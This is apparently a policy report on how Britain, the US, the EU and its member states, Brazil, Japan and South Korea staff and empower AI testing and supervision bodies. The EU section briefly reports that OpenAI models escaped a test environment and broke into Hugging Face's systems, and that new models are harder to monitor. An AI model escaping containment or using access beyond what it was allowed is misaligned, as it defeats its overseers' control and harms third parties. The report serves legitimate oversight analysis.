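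Public bodies attract staff partly by offering things other than money. In its August advertisement, AISI promises access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power, and the chance to publish and to work with the prime minister's AI adviser. A researcher at one company will rarely get to examine a competitor's unreleased model. The American centre can also offer access, but it can no longer promise researchers that their findings will be made public, which may put off people who need publications for their next job.

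Slow hiring is a more serious obstacle than low pay in some cases, because a government can change its procedures without much money. Class approvals and direct hiring both remove steps, though neither removes security checks. AISI's advertised process includes a work test and four interviews, so it is unlikely to fit into the week that applicants expect.

These examples show that governments can recruit some excellent people, but most of the examples come from the top of each organisation. They don't show how many candidates refused an offer or how many staff return to AI companies after two years. The end of AISI's 24-month appointments in 2027 will better test whether it can keep its specialists.

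### Does staffing explain Britain's results?

Transformer compares the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. The documents list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found. This suggests that AISI was more useful to the developers, but the developers chose what to include, and the American centre may have reported weaknesses privately or in classified form. The centre also spent some of its time on other work, such as the public comparisons of Chinese and American models that the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praises. Those comparisons wouldn't appear in an American developer's safety document.

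Flexible contracts probably don't explain why AISI finds more weaknesses, if it does. The American centre has them too, and its appointments can last longer. Both can hire experts from industry without the usual ranking of candidates. They differ more in how many people their budgets allow them to employ. A team three times the size can test several models at once, spend longer on each, and include specialists in biology, cybersecurity and software who find different kinds of weakness.

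Access to models seems a less likely explanation. AISI tests models from the leading companies before release, but the American centre has agreements with five of them and often receives versions without safeguards. The Americans may even have the advantage, since the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold models from British testers. How early a model arrives and how long testers can keep it matter more, but neither government publishes enough detail to compare the two countries on these points.

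Political backing has clearer effects. The American centre kept testing models after June 2026, according to Transformer's sources, but its public reports stopped on the administration's orders, so a change in staff can't explain why they ended. AISI's results, by contrast, reach British regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on cyberattacks. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. Money and political support are therefore the more likely reasons for Britain's stronger record, although Britain needed good staff to use them. The two countries differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each reason contributed.

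### Would closeness to the White House help?

ABC News reports that some people think the new reporting line could help the American centre, because working closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. The dispute over Mythos and Fable supports the point about prominence. The centre had technical knowledge, but officials with better access to the president made the decision. If the centre's staff had been in those discussions, their test results might have had more influence.

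Britain also shows that a testing body can work closely with the head of government and still produce useful results. According to the job advertisement for its director, the successful candidate should be able to advise ministers and hold a difficult position when the evidence requires it. AISI's August advertisement lists its direct line to the prime minister's office as an attraction of the job.

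Critics of the American arrangement fear that officials could change or suppress findings to suit AI companies. AISI faces some of the same pressure, but it publishes much of its research, so outsiders can compare what it found with what ministers did. The American centre has moved closer to political leaders while publishing less. If an official softened one of its reports, the public would have no earlier version to check it against, and a tester who objected might still be in a trial year.

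Extra funding is also uncertain, because Congress sets the centre's regular budget. Kratsios and members of both parties on the House science committee support more resources. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. The White House can help persuade Congress, but so far its greater attention has brought the centre new tasks faster than new money.

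## How do the European Union and its member states staff AI supervision?

Unlike the British and American testing bodies, the EU's AI Office is part of an institution, the European Commission, that can order a developer to provide access to its model and fine it for refusing. The Office's staff may therefore work on anything from designing a test to helping defend a fine in court. The Commission plans to hire many of the next recruits on contracts that start at one year.

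The AI Office shares supervision with national authorities. It supervises the providers of general-purpose models and, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. It also covers AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. For example, the AI Office supervises both OpenAI's model and a chatbot that OpenAI builds on it, but if a German software company builds a recruitment tool on the same model, the German authorities supervise the tool.

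### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and recruits under the general rules for EU staff, which provide for four main groups.

| Kind | Employer | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | The Commission | None |
| Temporary agent | The Commission | Up to six years in a permanent post |
| Contract agent | The Commission | Up to six years in the posts the AI Office is now advertising |
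| Seconded national expert | The home employer, usually a national administration | Up to four years, with rare extensions |

The European Commission (2026) says it hires temporary agents to fill vacant posts for a set time or to do highly specialised tasks. It hires contract agents in specialised fields where it has too few officials, and officials or temporary agents supervise them. National experts assist Commission staff, may not hold management posts, and can't commit the Commission to anything on their own.

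The European Commission's *European AI Office* puts the office's staff at more than 125 in six units, several of which promote AI rather than enforce rules on it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told parliament in a written answer that it had more than 140. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that this included over 40 people in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put that unit at 36 in late July. According to Politis, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them. None of these figures separates officials from contract staff.

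The next group of recruits will be contract agents. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 posts in the two enforcement units during 2027, if the budget allows. Contracts last one year at first and can be extended to a total of six. The work is central to enforcement, although the recruits' legal title is "contract staff for auxiliary tasks". Technology specialists will design and run model evaluations and investigate possible infringements in teams with lawyers. Paralegals will organise evidence and track deadlines.

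In Germany, people who investigate companies for the state would normally be career officials. The Commission has no equivalent rule. Instead, it relies on supervising its contract staff and making the formal decision itself.

The one-year starting contract could expire before a long case ends. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. An evaluator hired in January 2027 could therefore need at least one extension before a case reached a decision, and more if the developer went to court. If the Commission renews contracts routinely, six years should cover most of a case.

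### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission normally starts with a request for information under Article 91. It then evaluates the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or the scientific panel issues a formal alert. At either stage, it can impose a fine under Article 101 for ignoring a request or refusing access, without first proving that the model is dangerous.

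These steps need different staff. Lawyers can draft most of a request, but someone with technical training has to notice when a developer's answer leaves out the important test. An evaluation requires engineers and subject specialists, and imposing a fine requires lawyers, with the engineers available to explain the evidence.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen has reportedly confirmed that this set went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had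 neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the approach before August as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that the AI Office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

Incidents over the summer added to the workload. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By mid-September the Commission had sent formal questions to several companies about such incidents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and was discussing these environments with Anthropic and OpenAI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for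 more detail on how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission has so far relied mainly on asking developers for information. In a November letter, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers were still urging EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for more capacity to check those declarations. A small legal team can send a questionnaire to 30 companies, but a team of testers may need several weeks to check one developer's claim about its safeguards.

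### Who can act for the Commission?

Outside experts can advise the AI Office as members of the scientific panel, carry out an evaluation on its behalf under Article 92, or work for it under an ordinary contract.

The European Commission appoints the panel's members in a personal capacity, so they don't represent their employers (European Commission, 2025). The panel can issue alerts, help the AI Office develop tests, and advise on which models need the strictest supervision. It first met shortly before enforcement began, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh now chairs it.

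An alert can start an evaluation but doesn't decide the result. Even if the Commission appoints panel members to carry out the evaluation, it has to judge their findings itself.

The Commission has also bought technical help in bulk. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports a public tender worth €9 million in six lots. Five lots cover particular risks:

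- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over a model
- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society

The tender notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, says that contractors will support the monitoring of compliance, particularly the assessment of risks.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, an American non-profit research group, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes three years of work, including modelling the threats, developing tests and trying to get models to give dangerous help. The partners are SecureBio, which also builds biology tests with Britain's AISI, and SaferAI, an AI governance group. Three subcontractors supply more specialists. The consultancy Technopolis Group won work on risks to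 society, after helping the AI Office prepare the code of practice that many developers follow to show compliance.

These contracts give the Commission access to people it could not easily employ. Its own staff must be EU citizens, but a contractor can use American or British experts. But the amounts are modest. If all six lots run for three years, the €9 million comes to €3 million a year to cover every major risk from every leading developer.

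FAR.AI's consortium will also propose risk thresholds to guide later evaluations, and the Commission will need staff who can judge whether those thresholds are sensible. Some contractors also have views on how the AI Office should behave. SaferAI was among the organisations that asked the Commission in July to use its new powers with "confidence and resolve" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A developer facing a fine would probably cite that request in its defence, although it doesn't make SaferAI's technical work unreliable.

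### Does the Meroni doctrine stand in the way?

EU law limits how far an institution can hand its powers to an outside body. The rule comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that evened out scrap metal prices across the steel industry. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a payment demand based on their calculations, and the Court of Justice annulled the demand.

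The Court held that an institution can't give an outside body powers that the institution itself doesn't have, or exempt that body from duties that would bind the institution, such as giving reasons for decisions. The institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because the outside body would then be making policy in place of the institution that the treaties hold responsible.

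In 2014 the Court applied the doctrine less strictly when it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to ban the short selling of shares in an emergency. It relied on the detailed conditions that legislation set for using the power, and noted that the regulator was a public body created by EU law, unlike the private bodies in *Meroni*. A similar power for a private AI auditor to ban models would therefore be harder to defend.

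*Meroni* does not restrict the kind of contract the AI Office gives its own staff. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a contract agent who runs an evaluation works inside the Commission. The doctrine probably doesn't prevent outside experts from running tests under Article 92 either, since the Act expressly allows this and the Commission still makes the decision.

The risk is greater if the Commission adopts an expert's conclusion without examining it. Suppose FAR.AI's consortium tested a model, judged the danger unacceptable and recommended a recall. If the Commission copied that recommendation into an order, the developer could argue that the real discretion had passed to a private body. The Commission could answer this better if its own staff had checked the method and explained why the result justified a recall. Fixed scoring criteria would also help, as they did for the certifiers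 in *Rina*.

### Germany's law of July 2026

Germany passed its law implementing the EU AI Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), on 22 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline. The law makes the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy, the main supervisor of AI systems. The financial regulator covers AI in finance, existing product-safety authorities cover AI in products such as machinery, and the German states supervise their own public bodies. The AI Office continues to supervise frontier models.

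In its bill, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the German government estimated that the Federal Network Agency would need 33.2 posts for specialist tasks and 9.8 for support. Of the specialist posts, 23 are in the highest career group, which normally requires a master's degree. The bill also listed 13 posts at the federal cybersecurity office and eight at an agency that provides technology to the security services.

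The bill calls the Federal Network Agency's posts *Planstellen*. In German budget law, a *Planstelle* is a post for a career official, listed in the budget by salary grade and normally meant for a permanent task. This fits Article 33(4). But an agency can also place an ordinary employee in such a post, so the estimate doesn't prove that 43 career officials will do the work. For the cybersecurity office, the bill uses a broader phrase that also covers posts for employees.

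An independent chamber within the Federal Network Agency will supervise some of the most sensitive systems, including high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections. Its three members are the agency's president, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. They decide by majority and may not take instructions from anyone. Agency staff answer only to these members while working for the chamber. The chamber reports to parliament every year.

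The members also run an agency whose other AI work the digital ministry supervises. They must therefore accept the ministry's direction on, say, a recruitment tool, and refuse it on a police system. The law bans instructions to the chamber, but its section on the chamber adds no special protection against dismissal. Another provision limits independence more directly. If a federal tax authority breaks the AI Act, the Federal Network Agency needs the finance ministry's agreement to act. If the two can't agree in time, the case passes to the ministry, even if the agency's investigators have secure jobs.

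The law lets authorities call on members of the EU's scientific panel. They can also use private individuals as *Verwaltungshelfer*, or administrative helpers, particularly for technical work. The law also lets a new centre of expertise at the Federal Network Agency bring in outside specialists when it advises other authorities on difficult cases.

An administrative helper works under an authority's direction and has no public powers, unlike the entrusted private bodies that ran Hesse's clinics. The provision gives German authorities the legal basis that was missing in the Frankfurt speed-gun case. An authority could hire an engineer to examine an AI system, even remotely through the developer's software interface, while its own staff ordered the inspection and judged the results. The law mentions technical work only as the main example, so a court may still have to decide what else a helper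 can do.

### Spain and France

Spain created a separate agency for AI supervision, AESIA, in 2023. It belongs to a class of state agencies that can employ both career officials and contract employees. Some staff transfer from other public bodies and keep the status they had there. The agency selects others through its own competitions. Managers are a further category.

Article 9.2 of the basic statute of public employees applies to AESIA as it does to other Spanish authorities, so only officials may impose penalties and order companies to comply. Officials should also normally carry out formal inspections. Contract employees can build testing tools, analyse data and prepare technical material for an official to check. The 1984 statute on specialised technical posts may also help the agency hire AI engineers.

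France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, is a network rather than a new employer. The government set it up in early 2025 to coordinate four existing organisations:

- ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the computing research institute
- LNE, the national testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms

Testers keep the employment status they have at their home organisations. Permanent researchers at Inria are civil servants, for example, while LNE mostly employs people under private labour law. This mix causes fewer legal problems than it might elsewhere because the institute does research and evaluation and cannot punish companies. The arrangement lets France start quickly without recruiting a new workforce, but each organisation decides how much of its staff's time to spend on AI.

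### Are these bodies too small and too slow?

Critics have argued for years that the AI Office needs more people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. According to Christoph, the campaign group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills all 40 advertised posts and nobody leaves, the two units will grow from 71 people to 111.

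These targets are only estimates, and the people who made them favour strict enforcement. But the AI Office's workload has grown since then. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, gave it sole responsibility for many AI systems as well as models. The Commission has acknowledged that the office needs more staff, and MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan for 53 extra people to centralise enforcement and run a scheme for testing new products under supervision.

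Recruitment is also slow. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that hiring took several months and that candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000 and were taxed at low rates. The Commission's pay scales leave little room for technical allowances like those at Britain's AISI. At least two people had left the AI Office for AISI that year.

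The Commission's latest job advertisement suggests that hiring is still slow. Applications closed on 8 September 2026 for jobs that will open during 2027, so even the first recruits will have waited almost four months. Candidates must also pass a computer-based test and an interview, and offers depend on a budget that EU institutions had not agreed when the advertisement appeared.

The citizenship rule further narrows the pool of candidates. Transformer also reported pressure to balance nationalities, which one consultant described as an unwritten political wish. The European Commission says in its recruitment material that it selects strictly on merit and reserves no posts for particular countries. Both may be true, since managers can feel pressure to find a balanced group of candidates even without a formal quota.

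The AI Office has still attracted strong specialists. Early members of its safety unit came from Oxford, Google and AISI. The post of lead scientific adviser was vacant in autumn 2025, long after applications had closed, but the Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. Virkkunen's figure of over 40 safety staff suggests that the unit is no longer tiny, though AISI's technical team is still much larger.

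Some of the delay in enforcement has little to do with staff. Voss complained in autumn 2026 that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that the Hugging Face break-in fell into a legal grey area, because the Act generally exempts tests done before a model's release. More engineers could help the Commission understand such an incident but couldn't extend the law to cover it. Von der Leyen and her commissioners also had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the possible economic and diplomatic harm.

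National governments have been slower than the Commission. 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), citing Politico, reports that 16 countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their supervisors. By November 2026, ten of them had named supervisors only provisionally, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named none. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to begin legal proceedings against the late countries.

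Germany's government has responded to doubts about its staffing numbers by treating them as provisional. Its bill provides for a later evaluation of the law, which could lead to more posts. The EU's Digital Omnibus also gave national authorities more time by postponing the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that delays in setting up national authorities were one of the official reasons. The postponement doesn't give the AI Office more time, because its duty to supervise frontier models already applies.

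## How do Brazil and Asian governments staff AI oversight?

The European Commission can test a model and fine its developer, but few other authorities have both powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including Brazil and the EU. Almost every evaluation body in the study lacks the power to act on its results. Of the twenty, only the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models.

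Brazil is creating permanent posts at a data protection agency that can punish companies. Japan's AI safety institute can't punish anyone, and it borrows some of its staff from companies. South Korea's testers work in a research institute, and its investigators work in a ministry.

### Brazil

Brazil has so far relied on its data protection authority, the ANPD, to supervise AI companies when they use personal data. In July 2024, for example, the ANPD ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the ban in August, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object. AI is one of the authority's four enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027, according to a summary by the vendor Brownpipe.

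Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would expand the ANPD's role by making it the coordinator of a national network of AI regulators. Existing agencies would supervise AI in their own sectors. The bill then went to the lower house, and in August 2026 Schwab and colleagues still described Brazil as legislating.

Brazil's president turned the data protection authority (ANPD) into a regulatory agency in September 2025 through a provisional measure, which has the force of law for a limited time. Congress made the change permanent in February 2026, according to ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado*. *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (Imprensa Nacional, 2026) gives the agency control over its own decisions, administration and finances but keeps it attached to the Ministry of Justice.

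The Brazilian law creates 200 posts for specialists who will regulate data protection, inspect companies and enforce the rules. The posts are part of the agency career system that Congress set up in 2004, and the specialists gain tenure after three years. Congress chose career posts even though the Supreme Court had recently given legislatures more freedom to use ordinary labour contracts.

During an inspection, these specialists can close premises, seize goods and call the police if someone obstructs them. These powers work well against a company with offices and equipment in Brazil but are less useful against a frontier developer whose servers are abroad. An order about that developer's Brazilian service would probably have more effect.

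Congress created the 200 specialist posts and 18 senior or supervisory positions at no extra cost by converting 797 vacant administrative assistant jobs. Recruits must pass a public competition and then a training course. The pay scale, published by Imprensa Nacional, has run from R$17,726 to R$29,120 a month since April 2026. The same scale covers specialists at the other federal agencies, so the ANPD can't easily offer an AI engineer more than the aviation agency pays its own specialists. Britain's AISI avoids this problem by paying technical allowances.

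The agency is using temporary staff in the meantime. ANPD had 218 people in September 2025, including interns and outsourced workers, according to its own figures. That year, with the 200 career posts still unfilled, it ran a selection for up to 213 temporary employees. They work for a fixed period under a 1993 law on temporary needs, according to ANPD's *Edital de Convocação nº 4, de 11 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026). Palhares and Villela (2026), in *Cronologia*, estimate that the agency could have more than 400 people in 2026, compared with about 50 in 2021.

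In its first years as an agency, the ANPD may therefore depend on people without tenure for work that Congress intended for career officials. It also depends on officials from other public bodies, but it shouldn't lose them during the transition because the new law lets them stay without new permission from their home employers.

A board of directors makes the agency's main decisions. Its members serve staggered terms, and under the data protection law they lose their posts early only if they resign, receive a final criminal conviction or are dismissed after disciplinary proceedings. Most American commissioners no longer have this protection.

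The 2004 law on agency careers limits company influence by barring staff from working for companies their agency supervises. That ban doesn't by itself stop a temporary specialist from joining one of those companies when their contract ends.

### Japan

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five public research and technology bodies. The institute's secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

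The Japan AI Safety Institute has mostly written guides and built tools that companies can use to test their own systems. About ten companies joined a task force to suggest improvements to its main evaluation tool. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) sets out plans to start independent evaluations and to study how people could misuse frontier models. The institute also expects to give technical support to government investigations of problems such as deepfakes.

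The institute doesn't fine companies or approve models, as JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* points out. The Cabinet Office and the ministries decide policy and tell the institute what to work on.

Members of the Japan AI Safety Institute's secretariat are employees of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), according to *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), the institute's guide for job applicants and organisations that might lend it staff. The institute had 35 staff in December 2025, 20 of them full-time. It also pays some specialists by the hour as expert members, and companies can join its working groups unpaid.

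For each secondee, IPA signs an agreement with the home employer and pays that employer the secondee's salary at IPA's own rates. Most secondees work at the institute full-time but return to their company once a month to report on their work and find out what the company needs. Highly specialised secondees can work at the institute two or three days a week instead.

In return, companies can get new information from their secondees if it isn't confidential. They can also propose public projects that would help them, though the institute decides which ones to carry out.

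The guide's main protection against conflicts of interest is a procurement rule. A company can't bid for work that its secondee handles, but it can bid for the institute's other contracts. The guide has no rule on whether secondees may evaluate their own employer's model, although IPA may have one elsewhere. The lack of such a rule matters little while the institute writes general guidance. Once the institute tests particular models, a developer's secondee could help judge a competitor's product or learn how the institute plans to test the developer's own models.

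The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Japan. An insurer buys and uses AI but doesn't build frontier models, so that job is less of a problem than a similar one at OpenAI or Google would be. One of her two deputies also heads a centre at IPA, while the other works for the institute full-time.

Japanese ministries follow separate rules when they bring in outsiders. A 2000 law lets them hire specialists as fixed-term officials for up to five years. A 1999 law on exchanges with companies lets them take on a company's employee for up to three years, or five with an extension, but not in a post that handles licences or similar decisions about that company. A similar rule would suit the safety institute if it began to test models from companies that lend it staff.

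The Japan AI Safety Institute has trouble recruiting. In its March 2026 report, it blamed a general shortage of AI specialists and restrictions on how it can treat civil servants. It also described itself as a "virtual organization" that is slow to respond because its members follow different information rules and answer to several layers of management.

The institute had about 30 staff at the time. A government plan from December 2025 called for doubling that number immediately, and the prime minister has since spoken of matching Britain's roughly 200. If the institute can't raise salaries, it might need many more secondees to grow that much.

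### Japan's nationality principle

Japan allows only its own nationals to exercise public authority. In 1953 the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which advises the government on law, took the view that officials who exercise public authority or help form the will of the state must be Japanese. It treated this as self-evident, so the rule didn't need a statute.

Japan's Supreme Court considered a version of this principle in 2005. Chong Hyang-gyun, a Korean national born in Japan, worked for the Tokyo government as a public health nurse. Tokyo wouldn't let her take the examination for management posts. The court sided with Tokyo 13 to 2, reasoning that local officials who directly determine residents' rights and duties, or who make important policy decisions, should in principle be Japanese nationals.

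Some of Tokyo's management posts involved no such powers. The court still allowed the city to keep all management posts on a single track and close it to foreigners. European law is stricter with governments on this point, as the Italian port authority case shows.

The Japanese principle doesn't require tenure, so a Japanese official on a three-year contract could sign an order. It also allows foreign experts who only test models or give advice. The safety institute's recruitment guide lists a minimum score of 730 on the TOEIC English test but doesn't mention nationality. If parliament gave the institute power to order changes to a model, the people issuing those orders would probably have to be Japanese, but a foreign engineer could still run the tests. Security rules might limit that engineer's access to information, as they do in Britain.

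### South Korea

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024. It belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded research body, and ETRI's organisation list shows it as a separate unit. The AI Basic Act, the country's main AI law, provides for such an institute, but the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that Korea created one before the bill became law.

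The Act gives the legal powers to the Minister of Science and ICT. Under Article 40, the minister can demand data from an AI company or send officials to investigate a suspected breach. The minister can then order the company to stop or correct the breach, and may fine a company that disobeys (official translation as of April 2026, reprinted in *The Law of Stop*, 2026). The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which would be negligible for a frontier developer.

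Asia Economy reported that officials may enter a company's offices and examine its records. The ministry said it would need this power for cases such as deepfake crimes. It added the power in November 2024, on the same day that a parliamentary subcommittee approved the bill. Lawmakers reportedly passed it without much discussion, so they had little opportunity to consider what kind of staff could investigate a frontier model.

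Article 40 requires officials, but they need not be career officials. The Korean constitution protects the status of public officials, but ministries also employ officials on fixed terms. Officials have had little chance to use the Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The law firm Shin & Kim reports that the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for investigations, corrective orders and fines.

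The Korea AI Safety Institute hires its researchers through ETRI. It looks for people who have tested language models or worked on safety-critical software, nuclear systems or healthcare, according to its *AISI Career* page. The page doesn't give contract lengths or rules on shareholdings. When ETRI searched for the institute's first director in 2024, ETRI's president suggested he might recruit the head of an AI centre at the technology company Naver. Asia Economy's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* links this possibility to looser rules for public research institutes, which made it easier to attract such people.

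Even so, the institute has only six people who carry out technical evaluations. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) compares this with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, and adds that Korea has much less money and computing power. The comparison exaggerates the gap with Britain, because 200 is roughly AISI's whole staff and only about half of them are technical. The American figure is uncertain, since the Japanese institute's report puts the American centre at about 60 people. Six is still a very small team. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) links the figure to Lee Jeong-heon, a ruling Democratic Party lawmaker on parliament's science committee.

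Private companies do some of the testing in Korea. Selectstar, for example, designs tests for the AI services that businesses use and attacks those services to find weaknesses (정, 2026, *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*). The safety institute is meanwhile building a national system for evaluating AI.

The institute also cooperates with developers. In June 2026 it signed an agreement with OpenAI on the safety of the most advanced models and of AI in high-risk fields (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*). Such an agreement may give a small team knowledge it couldn't get alone, but it may also make the team reluctant to upset a partner whose help it needs.

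The Act contains one safeguard that doesn't depend on tenure, an article that treats certain people as public officials when courts apply criminal penalties (KLRI, 2026). Korean laws commonly use such provisions to extend bribery rules to outsiders who perform public tasks, much as German criminal law does.

Separating testers from investigators may make developers more willing to cooperate with the testers, who can't fine them, and it gives the testers less reason to look for results that support a case. But if the ministry suspects that a developer has ignored a serious risk, its officials will need help to understand the evidence, and the six evaluators may already be busy. Article 39 provides for entrusting tasks to others, which might let the ministry bring in the institute.

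### Can small institutes share the work?

Small institutes can test models together. Japan's institute, for example, has joined tests run by an international network of public testing bodies. Each body can contribute knowledge of its language and local risks without building a full testing team.

According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya's institute contributed to one of these tests by writing ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translating the test data into Kiswahili and marking some of the results. But Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform, set the scoring guidelines and led the analysis. The automatic graders disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so local reviewers could catch mistakes that the software missed.

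However, there is no evidence that Kenya could have started another round or repeated the tests on its own, which a regulator might need to do if it had to defend a decision in court.

### The three countries compared

| Country | Who tests? | Who decides? | Employment terms | Protection from company interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | ANPD inspects companies' use of personal data; its 2026 law gives it no specific task of testing frontier models | ANPD's board | 200 tenured career posts, temporary employees and staff from other public bodies | Fixed terms for directors; agency staff may not work for companies the agency supervises |
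| Japan | The AI Safety Institute, which is still building its own testing capacity | The Cabinet Office and ministries; the institute has no power to give orders | IPA employees, including full-time and part-time secondees; hourly paid experts | Companies can't bid for work their secondees handle |
| South Korea | The AI Safety Institute within ETRI; private firms also test AI services | The Minister of Science and ICT, using ministry officials as investigators | Researchers recruited through ETRI, on unpublished terms; public officials at the ministry | Testing is separate from enforcement; criminal rules for officials extend to some outsiders |

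## Does protected tenure make a regulator more competent or more independent?

Brazil is filling its data protection agency with officials who gain tenure after three years, while Britain's AISI hires some of its most senior specialists for two years. Supporters of tenure expect it to make officials more competent and more independent, because people who expect to stay have more reason to learn the job, and people who are hard to dismiss can more safely report results that a minister dislikes. The evidence that tenure improves competence is weaker than supporters often assume, partly because few studies separate its effects from those of careful hiring.

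### How tenure could produce expertise

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, built a mathematical model of a legislature and an official over two periods. In the first, the official decides whether to work to master the job. Much of what she would learn, such as how the agency keeps its records, is worth little to other employers, so she loses most of the benefit if she loses the post.

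In the model, the legislature decides how much discretion to give an official. It gives more to an expert, who can adapt policy to circumstances that legislators can't foresee. Some officials, the "zealots", care about policy, while the "slackers" care only about pay. Because the private sector pays more, slackers leave after the first period and choose not to develop expertise. Zealots will accept lower pay if they get enough influence over policy.

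A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that learning the job costs a zealot 10 units of effort, and that using her knowledge to shape policy is worth 7 units to her in each period. A private employer would pay her 2 units more in the second period, so staying is worth 7 − 2 = 5. If *p* is her chance of keeping the job, learning pays off when

7 + 5*p* > 10

So she will learn only if her chance of staying is above 60%. Tenure raises that chance, but if the private employer offered 5 units more instead of 2, she wouldn't learn even with a job for life, because 7 + 2 is less than 10.

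Officials need both tenure and discretion to have a reason to build expertise, because learning is worthwhile only if they can influence policy and expect to stay long enough to use what they learn. The model also implies that the experts who stay won't be neutral, since only people with strong views about policy find influence worth the lower pay.

### Does this apply to AI testers?

Gailmard and Patty limit their argument to expertise that loses at least some of its value outside the agency. If a skill is fully portable, other employers already reward people for learning it. Much of the skill involved in AI testing is portable. Someone who learns to get past an AI model's safeguards at AISI can do the same work at OpenAI for more money, so she has a good reason to learn even without tenure. The higher pay also makes her harder to keep, and in Gailmard and Patty's model, tenure doesn't work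 if the pay gap is large enough.

Testing skills also become outdated quickly. A tester who learned to grade answers to biology questions now has to assess models that carry out long computer tasks. Tenure gives her decades to use what she knows, but some of it may be obsolete in two or three years.

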